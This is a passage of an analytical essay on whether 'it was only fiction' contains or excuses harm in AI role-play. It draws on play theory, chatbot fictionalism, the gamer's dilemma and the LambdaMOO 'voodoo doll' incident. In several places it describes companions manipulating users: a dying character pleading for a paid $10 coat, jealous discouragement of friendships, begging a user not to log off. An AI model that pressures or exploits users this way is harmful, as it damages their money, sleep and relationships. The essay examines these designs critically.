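# Can a Fictional Frame Contain the Harm Done in AI Role-Play?

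## What AI role-play is and what it means to call something play

In AI role-play, a user acts out a story or a relationship with a character, and a computer program writes the character's lines. The user types or speaks, the character answers, and the exchange may last ten minutes or a year. The character can be a detective, a dragon, a television character or a boyfriend. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, report that Character.AI, a site where people build such characters and talk to them, has more than 20 million monthly active users. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite an estimate by the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

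Some people have been harmed during AI role-play, or say they have, and the operators (the companies that run the services) and some users have answered that it was only fiction. This answer relies on an old idea that what happens in a game has no effect outside it. It can also mean that nobody was at fault. Testing either claim requires some understanding of what an AI character consists of and what writers on play have meant by "play".

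### How an AI character is made

In AI role-play, a language model writes the character's lines. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The same model can write a pirate's lines for one user and a cover letter for another. It writes the pirate's lines because the service sends it a description of the pirate, along with the user's latest message, before each reply. Everything the model receives at that point is called the prompt, and users normally see little of it.

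A character's persona is its written description. In the system that *ANIMASK* (2026) describes, this is a single block of text that the software copies word for word into every prompt for that character. The block has sections for speech style and verbal tics, values, habitual reactions to given situations, relationships with the rest of the cast, secrets that only this character holds, and facts that the character does not know. Commercial practice is similar. *The Basics*, a guide from the role-play operator JanitorAI for users who write characters, explains a required box for personality, appearance and backstory, and suggests putting sample dialogue there too. It recommends staying under 2,500 "permanent" tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because a longer text may make the model worse at keeping track of the chat itself.

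A language model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the software has to supply the past each time. For a short scene, the transcript is enough. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) treats the running dialogue as the character's short-term memory and the persona as its long-term memory. Over months, the transcript grows too long, and the system has to store memories and choose which ones to supply. The software in *We Are What We Remember* (2026) selects memories at every turn and gives them to the model with a statement that it is playing a named role in "a fictional interactive story". When a character asks after a user's sick mother, the software has probably retrieved a stored memory of her illness in a similar way.

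The prompt also settles whether the model may step out of character, i.e. suspend the story to speak in earnest. The template in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) puts speech in quotation marks and actions between asterisks, and it forbids speaking for the user, ever stepping out of character, or disclosing that the character is an AI. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* has a similar rule about staying in character. Researchers wrote both prompts, and an operator may well write a different one. But they bring out an oddity of the medium, which is that the sentence declaring the exchange fictional can be in a prompt that the model receives but the user does not see.

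The author of the persona is often another user. Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million English-language greetings, the opening lines of characters on Character.AI, written by about a million users. An operator can hardly know each of these characters in detail, and even the author can't fully know how a character will behave. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of 2,468 chatbot descriptions from the site, points out that a description records how its creator wants the chatbot to behave, not how it does. Anyone assigning blame for a harmful line therefore has to consider the persona's author, the operator, the company that trained the model and the user who was steering the scene.

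### Companions and role-play systems

A companion, such as Replika, is an AI character designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user. A role-play system is a service where users act out scenes with AI characters, many of them written by other users. Character.AI and JanitorAI are examples.

The two overlap in use. Knox and colleagues count any AI system as a companion if it provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. By that test, the pirate becomes a companion once a lonely user starts coming back every evening to tell him about work. A companion can also become a role-play partner, as when a Replika user proposes a scene in a castle. The overlap matters because "only fiction" describes the castle scene more naturally than the talk about work, since the user's job is real.

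### Frames, circles and props

A fictional frame is the shared understanding that certain words and deeds belong to a story or game and that nobody means them seriously. When two actors perform together, it is clear enough who shares that understanding. With an AI character, the user, the author of the persona and the operator might share it, but they may never have communicated with each other.

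The idea that play has its own space goes back to the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga. In *Homo Ludens*, Huizinga (1949) writes that all play happens on a play-ground with a physical or imagined boundary, inside which special rules hold. The magic circle, third on his list of play-grounds, is only one example. Others include the arena, the card-table, the temple, the stage, the tennis court and the court of justice.

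Game designers popularized the phrase "magic circle". Eric Zimmerman recounts in *Jerked Around by the Magic Circle* that he and Frank Lantz found the words in Huizinga and used them in their design classes and in a 1999 magazine article. The term reached its full form in *Rules of Play*, the textbook he wrote with Katie Salen, and Zimmerman later wrote that he and Salen had "more or less invented the concept". *This Is Not a Game* (Salen and Zimmerman, 2003), an essay that draws on the textbook, uses the term as shorthand for "a special place in time and space created by a game". It gives the example of a backgammon set that is decoration on a coffee table until two people sit down to play, when the position of every piece starts to matter. Critics attack a stronger sense of the term, in which the magic circle is a space apart where play suspends ordinary rules and consequences. Stenros's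 *In Defence of a Magic Circle* traces the long dispute over whether anything of the kind exists.

Because the boundary around play is invisible, players need a signal to mark it. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson reached this conclusion at a San Francisco zoo in January 1952, where he watched two young monkeys do things that resembled fighting but that both he and the monkeys clearly understood were not. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) reasoned that the monkeys could do this only if they could exchange some signal that "this is play". The signal means that the present actions "do not denote what those actions for which they stand would denote". A playful nip stands for a bite, but it does not denote an attack, as a bite would.

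The signal that something is play can fail. Bateson cites a peace-making ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side is allowed to strike the other. If someone mistakes a ritual blow for a real one, the ceremony turns into a battle. He also describes a more complex kind of game built around the question "Is this play?", such as the hazing of initiates. Role-play with a character that never steps out of the story or admits to being software may come close to this kind of game, at least for a user who has begun to ask that question.

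The philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe is about what goes on in the player's mind. If children in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears, every stump becomes a prop. Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, defines a prop as something in the real world that determines what is "fictional", his word for whatever is true within the game. A stump hidden under leaves makes it true in the game that a bear is lurking there, even if no child has noticed it. On this theory, novels and films are props too, and engaging with them correctly means imagining what they prescribe.

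Imagining something is different from believing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), a liar who believes his pants are on fire will pour water on himself, but one who only imagines it will not. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this separation quarantining, as when children who "spill" pretend tea do not expect a wet table. She calls failures of the separation contagion, as when someone who has imagined a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door.

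The text on a role-player's screen is a prop in this sense. If a ship's cook writes that he is freezing, it is fictional that he is freezing, and the reader is meant to imagine it without believing it. Unlike a stump, which stays as it is, a language model produces new props in response to whatever the player has just said.

### Containment and excuse

"It was only fiction" can mean that what happens in play does no harm to anyone's life outside it (containment), or that harm does get out but nobody is to blame for it because it arose in play (excuse). In boxing, harm can be excused without being contained. A boxer who breaks his nose in the ring still has a broken nose on the way home, but if the match was fair, his opponent did nothing wrong, because both men agreed to take punches. They did not agree to bites, or to blows after the bell. The excuse covers only harm within the scope of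 consent, meaning what a player agreed to undergo by joining the game.

The two claims need different evidence. Containment is about cause and effect, so showing that a game left one person worse off refutes it for that case. Excuse is about responsibility, which depends on what the player knew and agreed to and on what the other side did. Anyone who argues excuse accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that harm reached beyond the fiction. The two claims therefore cannot both be true of the same injury, though someone can still argue excuse as a fallback in case containment fails.

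Salen and Zimmerman quote the psychologist Michael Apter, who describes the player as standing behind a protective frame, "confident that no harm can come". The player's confidence doesn't prove that no harm will come, and a player who feels quite safe may even take less care.

Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if people end up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Because of the second comparison, a companion that cheers up a lonely user but jealously discourages her from seeing friends may count as harmful even if she is better off than she would be with no companion.

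It also matters who bears the harm. Users can lose money, sleep or friends, and Knox and colleagues refer to suicides allegedly caused in part by intense relationships with AI companions. Some bereaved families have sued. Third parties can also suffer, such as a neglected husband or a classmate whose name and face someone gave to a character. Play is a much weaker excuse for harming them, because they never joined the game or consented to any part of it.

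Some harm befalls only a character, as when the ship's cook drowns in chapter four. Containment is most plausible here, because nobody outside the story need be worse off. Knox and colleagues consider possible harms to the AI itself only for their effects on people who perceive them. One such effect appears in a post they reproduce, by a Replika user who writes "I know this is an AI, a program" but still worries about what will become of the character once the user can no longer talk to her. So a character's possible misfortune can worry a real person who does not seem to have mistaken the character for a human being.

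### A gift that costs ten dollars

Suppose that Dana has been role-playing a sea voyage for some weeks with an AI that plays the ship's cook. One night the cook writes that someone has stolen his coat and that he will not last until morning, and he begs Dana for a new coat. A button under the message offers one for $10. Dana pays, and the cook thanks her. She does not have much money, and she lies awake afterward, worrying partly about the $10 and partly about the cook.

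The begging is fictional, since there is no cook and no cold. In Bateson's terms, the plea stands for begging but not for the need that real begging would express. The cook's suffering is contained in the story, and there is nothing to excuse, because no cook has come to harm. But the plea also reached a real customer next to a real price, and as a sales message it is not fictional.

Dana's $10 payment is real, and Huizinga defines play as "connected with no material interest", so the payment falls outside play. The game has therefore had an effect outside itself, though not necessarily a harmful one. If the coat gave Dana an evening's pleasure that she would gladly pay for again, she may have lost nothing. If she is worse off, containment fails and the operator has to argue that the harm is excused. Bateson offers a respectable model for that argument when he mentions poker players who play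 for dollars and insist that the loser accept the loss as part of the game. Dana, too, saw the price and pressed the button. But she had joined a sea story, and it is not obvious that someone who agrees to storms and mutinies has also agreed to sales pitches from a dying friend. The excuse would fail outright if the service had charged her card merely because she wrote, within the story, that she handed the cook a coat.

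Dana's distress is harder to explain, because its object does not exist and yet it is keeping Dana awake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* sets out rival accounts of such feelings. Walton argued that they are make-believe, so a moviegoer who shrieks at a blob on the screen is not genuinely afraid. Others hold that people can have real emotions about things they do not believe to exist, or that a successful fiction creates the illusion that its characters do exist. Bateson also treats the feelings as real. He writes that a man who sees a spear fly at him out of a 3D film feels the full terror, although there is no spear in the movie house.

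The make-believe account gives the best support for containment, since pretended distress would be one more event inside the story. But the account only classifies the feeling, and Dana loses the same sleep whichever theory is correct. Real distress does not by itself refute containment either, because people pay to weep at tragedies. If Dana's sorrow ends with the scene and she is glad to have felt it, there is no harm to contain. If she goes to work the next day without having slept and is worse off for it, containment has failed, and the question is whether she had agreed to anything like that. Presumably she had agreed to be moved. But if she had told the cook in earnest that she could not afford the coat and the begging had continued, it would be hard to argue that she had agreed to that when she began the role-play.

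## The view that play is a separate and protected space

The writers who first described the boundary around a game thought that players need it, though in Dana's case it looks mainly like a way for an operator to avoid responsibility. Huizinga argued that a game exists only because everyone in it accepts rules that have no force elsewhere. He noticed that players forgive a cheat more easily than a spoil-sport. The cheat pretends to keep the rules, so the game can continue, but the spoil-sport refuses to go along with the game at all and so destroys what the players were doing together.

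The French sociologist Roger Caillois, in *Man, Play and Games*, also made separateness part of the definition of play, saying that a game has limits of time and space that the players fix in advance. But he rejected Huizinga's claim that play excludes all material interest, because that would rule out gambling. He counted a card game as play because it produces nothing and only moves the stakes from one player to another. (Dana's $10 doesn't count as play even by this looser definition, since it went to a company doing business.) Caillois also thought that games go bad when ordinary life mixes with them. In make-believe, this happens when the player comes to believe in the role, so on his account the boundary protects the player as well as the game.

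### Castronova's closed worlds

The most ambitious version of the view concerns online game worlds such as EverQuest, where thousands of people at once play characters in a fantasy land. In *The Right to Play*, the economist Edward Castronova (2004) draws on Huizinga to argue that nothing with real moral consequences can be a game. In his account, players only act as if the outcome matters, and the one morally serious thing they can do is end the game by spoiling the pretence. This test is stricter than Huizinga's own list of play-grounds suggests, since the list includes the court of justice, where the verdict matters to the defendant.

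Castronova wanted to protect game worlds as a refuge, where a player can be a thief without going to jail or a tycoon without paying tax, and can build an identity unconnected to their job. He argued that people have a right to such places, citing the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on rest and leisure and on taking part in cultural life.

Castronova's argument for treating these worlds differently in law draws on sport. When the basketball player Allen Iverson steals the ball, his opponent cannot have him arrested. Similarly, if a character called Nicky the Thief steals 100 gold pieces within the rules of a game, the South Korean authorities do not intervene, but they do if Nicky's owner hacks the server to take the same 100 pieces. Castronova suspected that most governments and players would accept this distinction between acts within a game's rules and acts outside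 them.

Castronova admitted, however, that the boundary between game worlds and the outside world was wearing away, largely through trade. Players were selling magic wands and gold on eBay, and a single Jedi character from the game Star Wars Galaxies was worth about $2,000. He explained the erosion as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using up something they all share. A basketball player who ignores the rules gets thrown out or ends the game, so he has no reason to do it, but someone who brings outside money into a game world stays in and does better than before. EverQuest's traders once had to shout their wares and haggle, which suited the medieval setting but was tiresome, and eBay offered an easier market. In 2002 the developers gave players automatic sellers with fixed prices. Each change was convenient but made the world a little less medieval. Conversation also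 wore away the boundary, since players in the Star Wars cantina were likely to be discussing the weather in their home towns.

As a remedy, Castronova proposed a new legal act called "interration", named after incorporation. Incorporation creates a fictional person, the company, so if Smith's company loses a ship, its creditors can take the company's assets but not Smith's house. Interration would similarly create a fictional place. A charter would make a world "closed", so ordinary courts would have no power over events inside it and disputes would go only to whatever procedure the owner provided. All other worlds would be "open" and fully subject to ordinary law.

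In return, the owner of a closed world would have to keep its economy apart from the real one. That might mean banning gifts between players, because every eBay sale ended with one character giving another something valuable and getting nothing back in the game. The state would probably also demand reliable records of users' identities. It could revoke the charter of an owner who stopped making an effort, and it would not grant one to a world designed to make people miserable or violate their dignity.

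When Castronova describes a closed world as a place where nothing matters, he is proposing a rule for the state to impose. He doesn't claim that players feel that way. He writes that some of them think about suicide after a guild (a club of players) expels them, and he expects his law to send theft victims home "unsatisfied, perhaps distraught". So his proposal doesn't show that a fictional frame contains harm. It amounts to a very broad excuse, which the state would grant in advance because it believes that people are better off having such places.

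Few AI services would qualify for this protection. A service that charges a subscription still could, because the objection is to buying and selling things that belong inside the fiction. But the coat that Dana bought for the ship's cook is one of those things. Talking with a companion about the user's job also brings ordinary life into the play, much as happened in the cantina.

### Balkin's two freedoms

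The constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin (2004), in *Virtual Liberty*, thought it unrealistic to expect the law to stay out of game worlds, because people had put too much time, energy and money into them and what happened there affected both players and outsiders. He asked instead how the law could protect the independence of these worlds, and he distinguished the interests of players from those of the people who build the worlds.

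The freedom to play is the players' freedom to take part in the world through their characters and to interact with each other. The freedom to design is the operator's freedom to build and run the world as it sees fit, by writing the software and setting the terms that players must accept. These freedoms usually support each other. In Balkin's example, someone who chooses to play a mistreated prisoner in a game set in a prisoner-of-war camp cannot complain that he is unable to order room service, because the misery is part of the game he picked. Similarly, a user who asks an AI character for a horror story cannot complain that it is frightening.

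The freedoms can also conflict. An operator may run its world without regard for its players or change the rules halfway through, and players who have spent months building an identity there cannot easily leave. Leaving is at least as hard for someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year.

Balkin held that the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee should protect much of what happens in virtual worlds, but that its strength should depend on the operator's conduct. An operator that encourages people to treat virtual objects as property and trade them for real money should not be able to use free speech to shield its business practices. One that tries to keep commerce out can expect more protection. He also noted that legislatures can override the operator's terms, for instance through consumer protection law. Balkin liked the idea of interration, but in his version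 operators would choose what kind of world to run and what they owed players, and players would know their free-speech rights before joining.

This view is easier to defend than the idea of a closed world, because it does not require claiming that events in the game have no consequences. But it applies only partly to AI, because much of the value Balkin saw in the freedom to play came from people playing together. A user alone with an AI character has no fellow players to hurt, but also lacks the community Balkin wanted to protect.

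### Pretending with a chatbot

Other people help to keep up the pretence in a game world, but with an AI character it depends much more on the user's state of mind. Fictionalists about chatbots hold that users know what they are talking to and willingly make believe that it is somebody.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) reaches this view through a puzzle about language. According to the main philosophical theories, words have meaning because a speaker intends to communicate something, follows a social convention or stands in the right causal relation to the things the words refer to. Chatbots seem to do none of these things, so their output should, strictly speaking, be meaningless. Yet people read it and reply. Mallory argues that they are playing a game of make-believe in Walton's sense, with the text as a prop, and are not deluded.

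His main example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist. It mostly repeated what people typed and asked them to say more. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign that a simple program could easily produce delusional thinking in normal people.

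Mallory replies that the secretary was more plausibly typing about private matters and did not want a colleague to watch. If she had really taken the program for a person, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. People also cry at the theatre without being deluded.

This is a good argument against reading delusion into every show of feeling, but it is an inference about one woman whom Mallory never met, and he grants that Weizenbaum, unlike him, was there. He also grants that some people are deluded about chatbots, but claims that delusion is neither necessary nor normal.

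The argument works because beliefs affect what people do and plan. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) uses a similar test to separate belief from "imaginative affirmation", in which a user imagines that a chatbot has feelings but does not rely on this in practical reasoning. By this test, someone who tells the ship's cook to keep warm is probably imagining, while someone who cancels a holiday so that the cook will not be lonely may have come to believe that the cook has feelings.

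A fictionalist does not have to assume that the user consciously decides to pretend. A widow who types to a chatbot that imitates her husband knows that he is dead, but she may still slip into their old way of talking without first telling herself that this is make-believe. A child can likewise play pirates for an afternoon without repeatedly saying that it is a game.

The philosopher Tom Roberts defends a related view in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). In the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he describes these fictions as interactive and "self-involving", meaning that the user is in the story too. In the University of Exeter's press release about the paper, *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts says that people enjoy the company of AI characters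 but know that little is at stake morally. This would explain why they have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off, and do not worry that it is bored while they are away.

One Replika user in *Digital Companionship* (2025) went for walks in the park with his companion and still kept its "make-believe" world separate from real life, as fictionalists would predict. But about half of the Replika users in that study thought the chatbot really had humanlike qualities, and some felt morally responsible for it whether or not they thought so.

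Even where the account is right about users, it is awkward support for the idea that a fictional frame contains harm. Mallory wants to explain how people learn things from chatbots. If Siri says that a film starts at eight, it is only fictional that anyone has told the user so, but the user still goes to the cinema at eight. He compares this to treating the marks on a pocket calculator's screen as answers. The pretence is useful in such cases because people act on the information outside it. They can act on bad advice in the same way, even if they never mistake the character for a person. Roberts warns that a friendly character may persuade users of things that are false or unethical.

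It is possible to accept that AI role-play is fiction and still deny that this excuses the harm it does. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the fictionalist account is illuminating but deny that it settles the ethical worries, which include emotional dependency and exploitation. Voinea, Register and colleagues go further in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*. They agree that a chatbot is a fictional character and compare it with novels and video games, partly by how much control the creator has over what the user experiences, but they conclude that companies bear responsibility when conversations lead to harm.

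### What fans gain from AI characters

The case for protecting this kind of play also depends on what people get out of it. Heimberger (2025), in *Character.AI and the quest for immersion in fan fiction practices*, treats conversations on Character.AI as a successor to self-insert fan fiction, in which fans write themselves or their readers into the world of a favorite book or show. These stories often use the placeholder "Y/N" for "your name", but they also tend to describe the heroine's hair or body, which shuts out readers who look different. On Character.AI, users can describe themselves instead, and Heimberger thinks this can be especially affirming for fans of color and LGBTQ fans, who find fewer people like themselves in the written stories.

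Unlike a hero in a novel, a chatbot version of him can also reply to a fan who loves him and say that he loves her too. Her replies steer the plot, so she is both reader and author. Heimberger draws on the psychologists Marina Rain and Raymond Mar, who argue that fictional characters offer closeness without the risk of rejection. The chats thus offer a refuge, as the game worlds of 2004 did, but usually for one person at a time.

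Heimberger based these conclusions on reading the site's Reddit forum and using the service herself, so they do not show how common such experiences are. Her account of the benefits is more credible because she is critical of generative AI, which she calls unethical for its environmental damage and its use of stolen training material.

She also retells an anonymous Reddit post by someone who had found refuge in a chatbot of Arthur Morgan, a character from the video game Red Dead Redemption 2. After six months of talking to it, the writer had grown closer to it than to the person they were about to marry. The partner found the romantic and sexual messages and called off the wedding. If the post is true, the fictional frame did not contain the harm, which reached a partner who had never taken part in the role-play. Yet it is hard to see what the operator did wrong merely by providing a romantic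 character to an adult who wanted one.

### Cruelty without a victim

Suppose a user has the ship's cook flogged in a role-play. If the fictionalists are right, the user has hurt nobody, because the cook does not exist. An adult may therefore put torture, betrayal or murder into a story, as novelists do. This reasoning assumes that the software itself has no feelings. Roberts supports the assumption by asking how a digital system could have the emotions and perceptions that seem to depend on a living body. Someone who takes fluent conversation as evidence of a mind would reject the assumption. The reasoning also does not cover characters based on real people.

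In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck showed that the argument from the missing victim would also permit acts that most people condemn. His "gamer's dilemma" concerns what players do to computer-controlled characters. Ali's *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015) describes virtual murder as an act that would have been murder if the game's world had been real. Most players commit such murders regularly and think them permissible because nobody is harmed. But nobody is harmed in virtual child abuse either, as John Danaher points out in a 2014 summary of Luck's argument for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology. Three plausible claims therefore cannot all be true: virtual murder is permissible, virtual child abuse is not, and there is no relevant moral difference between them.

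Some philosophers argue that virtual child abuse differs from virtual murder because it involves sexual depictions of children and is therefore child pornography. Others point to harm to particular social groups or to the player's own moral character. These replies preserve the common view that virtual murder is acceptable and virtual child abuse is not. But they weaken the theory of protected play, because they imply that an act can be wrong even if the fictional character it is done to cannot be wronged.

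Others reject the common view. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong too, without relying on evidence that games make people violent. *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* holds that some instances of both virtual murder and virtual child abuse are permissible and others are not, depending on the context in which the game presents the act. On that view, a massacre might be acceptable in a story about the horror of war but would not be if the game offered it purely for enjoyment.

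The different reactions to the two acts may also be matters of taste rather than moral judgments. *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* attributes them to conventions about what belongs in a video game. And people may not react as differently as Luck supposed. Hemmingsen reports that when Paul Formosa and colleagues asked people about both acts in 2023, the respondents considered both morally unacceptable. This weakens any defence of dark role-play that assumes everybody already accepts virtual murder.

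The dilemma leaves plenty of room for dark stories. A murder mystery or a scene of cruelty on a ship can still be acceptable, and an operator can allow both while refusing sexual scenes with child characters, as long as its reason isn't that the scenes have a victim. But the operator cannot defend every scene by pointing out that the characters do not exist.

The debate has mostly been about what games depict. *Dark Patterns Meet the Gamer's Dilemma* (Montefiore and Formosa, 2025) argues that a game's systems need the same scrutiny. For example, a companion might beg its user to stay every night when she tries to log off and go to bed. As a scene, this is much tamer than a murder, but a critic could object that the operator has built software that pressures a real person. Defenders of protected play can accept that objection, because Castronova and Balkin both made legal protection depend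 partly on how the operator runs the game.

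## The view that play never was separate

Castronova thought the trade in game gold was wearing away a boundary that had once protected players. Other scholars looked at the same trade and concluded that the boundary had never existed.

The media scholar Mia Consalvo (2009) starts *There is No Magic Circle* with a scene from the online game Final Fantasy XI. A crowd of players gathered around a character called Kofgood at an auction house, slapping and poking him and shouting that he and his associates were ruining the economy. Consalvo explains that they were angry because he was allegedly selling the game's gold for real money, which broke the operator's rules, not because he had cornered the market in a weapon.

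The quarrel was about an outside business and its effect on prices inside the game, so it involved both the game and the world outside it. Consalvo had found the same mixture when she interviewed players about cheating. They disagreed about what counted as cheating, and most felt a need to justify it. Sue used cheat codes only after she had finished a game once without them. Paul cheated against other people only because "everyone else was cheating and we all knew it". If ordinary morality did not apply inside games, it is hard to see why either would have needed an excuse.

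Consalvo's longest example is the glider, a program that plays World of Warcraft while its owner does something else. It walks a character along a fixed path, killing and looting whatever it meets. The game's operator, Blizzard, treated this as cheating and sued the makers. But some people used the glider to build up characters for sale, while others wanted to skip dull stretches they had already played several times. Some other players resented the automatic characters for using up resources and killed them repeatedly, while others may have been glad to find the dangerous monsters already dead. Consalvo objects that someone who asks only whether the glider breaks the rules will miss these motives and effects.

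She proposes replacing the circle with the "frames" of the sociologist Erving Goffman, which are people's working understanding of what is going on. A wedding and a wedding rehearsal look alike, but the guests know which one they are at. Gary Alan Fine, who studied fantasy role-players in the 1980s, found three frames in use at the same table: common-sense knowledge, the rules of the game and the world of the story. Players switched between them quickly, for instance when a phone rang. Dana used all three when she read the cook's plea for a coat. She knew what $10 meant to her, knew the button would charge her, and imagined the cold.

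Consalvo concludes that the ordinary rules of life do apply in games, "in addition to, in competition with, other rules". Her examples support this well, but they mostly show ordinary life affecting games, while containment is a claim about whether harm in a game spreads to life outside it. The worst thing the glider does to anyone is crowd a hunting ground.

The anthropologist Thomas Malaby addressed consequences more directly in a 2006 post on the blog Terra Nova. He argued that games are never fully separable from the rest of life and "never entirely 'consequence-free'", and that researchers should find out what is at stake in each game instead of assuming that it is harmless. Watson (2019), in *Games*, quotes Malaby's 2007 definition, which makes "contrived contingency" the core of a game. People deliberately set up something uncertain, within limits that are only partly closed, and give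 meaning to the outcome. The definition doesn't require a game to be fun or safe.

Play always takes time from the rest of the player's life, whatever happens in the story. In *Erasing the Magic Circle*, Calleja (2012) cites Nick Yee's finding that players of online role-playing games spent an average of 22 hours a week on them, and that about half of them also had full-time jobs. One player, who had wanted to escape from real life, ended up running a guild, called it a chore, and complained that "politics and social etiquette followed me in". Someone who talks to an AI companion until three every morning loses sleep even if the conversation is delightful.

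### Whether anybody believed in a closed circle

Zimmerman replies that the critics are attacking a view nobody holds. He names Consalvo, T. L. Taylor and Marinka Copier among those who have set out to overthrow the magic circle, and asks which naive theorist they have in mind. He uses the term to mean only that things take on new meanings during a game, an idea he finds "so simple as to be almost banal". He adds that a friendship between two chess players will still affect how they play.

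Zimmerman admits that he quotes none of the critics he complains about. Calleja does quote the other side, citing the description in *Rules of Play* of the space inside the circle as "enclosed and separate from the real world". The same book also treats games as open or closed depending on whether one studies them as rules, as experience or as culture, so Zimmerman can fairly complain that people misread it, though the sentence Calleja quotes encourages the misreading. Malaby (2009), in *Game as Cultural Form, Play as Disposition*, blames older writers, Huizinga and especially Caillois, for the idea that games are "culturally sequestered and consequence-free", while conceding that Huizinga contradicts it elsewhere. Castronova comes close to the same idea when he claims that nothing with real moral consequences can be a game.

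So the strict view had at least some support in print. For AI role-play, its use as a defence matters more than its standing among scholars. People who say "it was only fiction" after somebody has been hurt are relying on it, even if they haven't read Huizinga.

The game scholar Jesper Juul offers a better defence of the circle in *The Magic Circle and the Puzzle Piece* (2008). He points out that it is very rude to snatch the salt away from someone reaching for it at dinner, but when the same two people play Ludo later that evening, one may capture the other's last piece without giving offence. This difference is hard to explain with a theory that denies any boundary. Juul does not think the boundary is perfect, since a player who is about to beat their boss or a child may decide that it would be wiser to lose.

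The Ludo example is about what people are allowed to do to each other. The player whose piece is captured still loses, and may be upset about it, but has no grounds to complain. In this report's terms, Juul has shown how play can excuse a harm, but not that play contains it. He himself says that games are "not exactly harmless".

Juul also suggests replacing the circle with a puzzle piece, because a piece has several different edges and may or may not fit what surrounds it. A game may take more time than the player has, for instance, or need more players than are in the room. The metaphor suits AI role-play well because it directs attention to the particular user, which asking whether play is separate does not. The same romantic character may fit easily into the life of someone who chats for twenty minutes before going out with friends, but badly into the life of someone who has stopped going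 out.

In *Half-Real*, Juul instead distinguishes a video game's rules from its fiction. The rules are real, and so is winning, but the dragon that the player kills to win is fictional. By this account, the coat that Dana bought was fictional and the charge to her card was real. The division is less tidy when a game consists entirely of text, because the player really reads the words even though the events they describe are fictional. In 1993, some people at LambdaMOO were distressed by what they read there.

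### LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO was a large mansion described in words, stored in a database on a Xerox research computer in Palo Alto and open to anyone on the internet. Users typed what their characters said and did, and everyone whose character was in the same room saw the text on their screens. The journalist Julian Dibbell, a member, described what happened there in *A Rape in Cyberspace*, published in The Village Voice in 1993.

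On a Monday night in March, a character called Mr. Bungle, run by a young man at a New York University computer, used a program called a voodoo doll in the mansion's crowded living room. Each user normally had sole control of their own character, but the doll produced sentences in which other people's characters did things their users had not written. Mr. Bungle made it appear that two characters, legba and Starsinger, were performing sexual acts with him and with others, and later that they were injuring themselves. Players threw him out of the room, but the doll worked just as well from a distance. He continued until an experienced player arrived with a gun that shut its target in a cage. The gun and the cage stopped the doll, although they were as fictional as Juul's dragon.

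The woman who played legba, a doctoral student in Seattle, posted a statement the next evening. She wrote that voodoo dolls were mostly amusing and that she was generally against restrictions, but she wanted Mr. Bungle gone. "Mostly, I trust people to conduct themselves with some veneer of civility," she added. Months later she told Dibbell that tears had been running down her face as she typed. On the second day after the attack she formally asked for Mr. Bungle to be "toaded", giving the reason "He hurt us both." At LambdaMOO, toading meant deleting both the character and the account.

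Within a day, about 50 players had backed her and perhaps a dozen had objected. Some objectors said no rule forbade what Mr. Bungle had done. Others said victims should protect themselves with the @gag command, which hid another player's words from the user's screen. But a gagged attacker could still humiliate his victim in front of everyone else in the room, and she would have read his first lines before she could gag him.

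There was also nobody to decide the matter. Only the "wizards", the programmers who ran the database, could delete a player, and four months earlier they had announced that they would no longer settle quarrels. About 30 characters met on the third evening to discuss what to do. Mr. Bungle turned up, and when they asked why he had done it, he called it an experiment, "purely a sequence of events with no consequence on my RL existence" (RL is real life). That may well have been true of his own life, but the complaint was about what he had done to other people's lives.

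The meeting broke up without a decision, and a wizard called JoeFeedback deleted Mr. Bungle on his own authority. Pavel Curtis, LambdaMOO's principal architect, responded to the affair by building a system of petitions and votes that bound the wizards. Within eight months, the players had used it to set up arbitration and a command for ejecting violent guests. Meanwhile, Mr. Bungle's user got a new internet account and came back under another name.

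The players took the attack seriously without confusing it with a physical rape. They often used the word "rape", but they showed little interest in going to the university or the police, and they punished the attacker's character for what it had done to other characters. So people can be hurt in a world they know is made of text.

Dibbell explains the power of the text in two ways. He thinks online sex involves our mental image of our bodies, so an attack on a character can reach that image directly. He also argues that typing a command, unlike ordinary speech, makes something happen, as pulling a trigger does. The second explanation is too broad, since a command to describe a sunset also makes something happen. It seems more important that the doll took away each woman's control of the character that stood for her, in front of people who knew her by that character. Someone who read the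 same sentences in a novel would have lost no such control. The role-play template in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* protects the same sort of control by forbidding the AI to speak for the user.

Dibbell was not there that night, and he warned readers that he might be too immersed in the place to be a good guide to it. Still, one woman crying at her keyboard is enough to refute the claim that events in a fictional world never hurt anyone outside it. Legba's player had put up with amusing dolls, which meant accepting that others might sometimes make her character do silly things. The excuse fails here too, because the lack of a written rule against the rest does not mean she had agreed to it.

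### A victim who did not exist

Mr. Bungle's victims knew that a person had chosen to do this to them, and that was presumably part of the hurt. No person chooses an AI character's lines, so a different kind of case is needed to show whether people react strongly when there is plainly no one on the other side.

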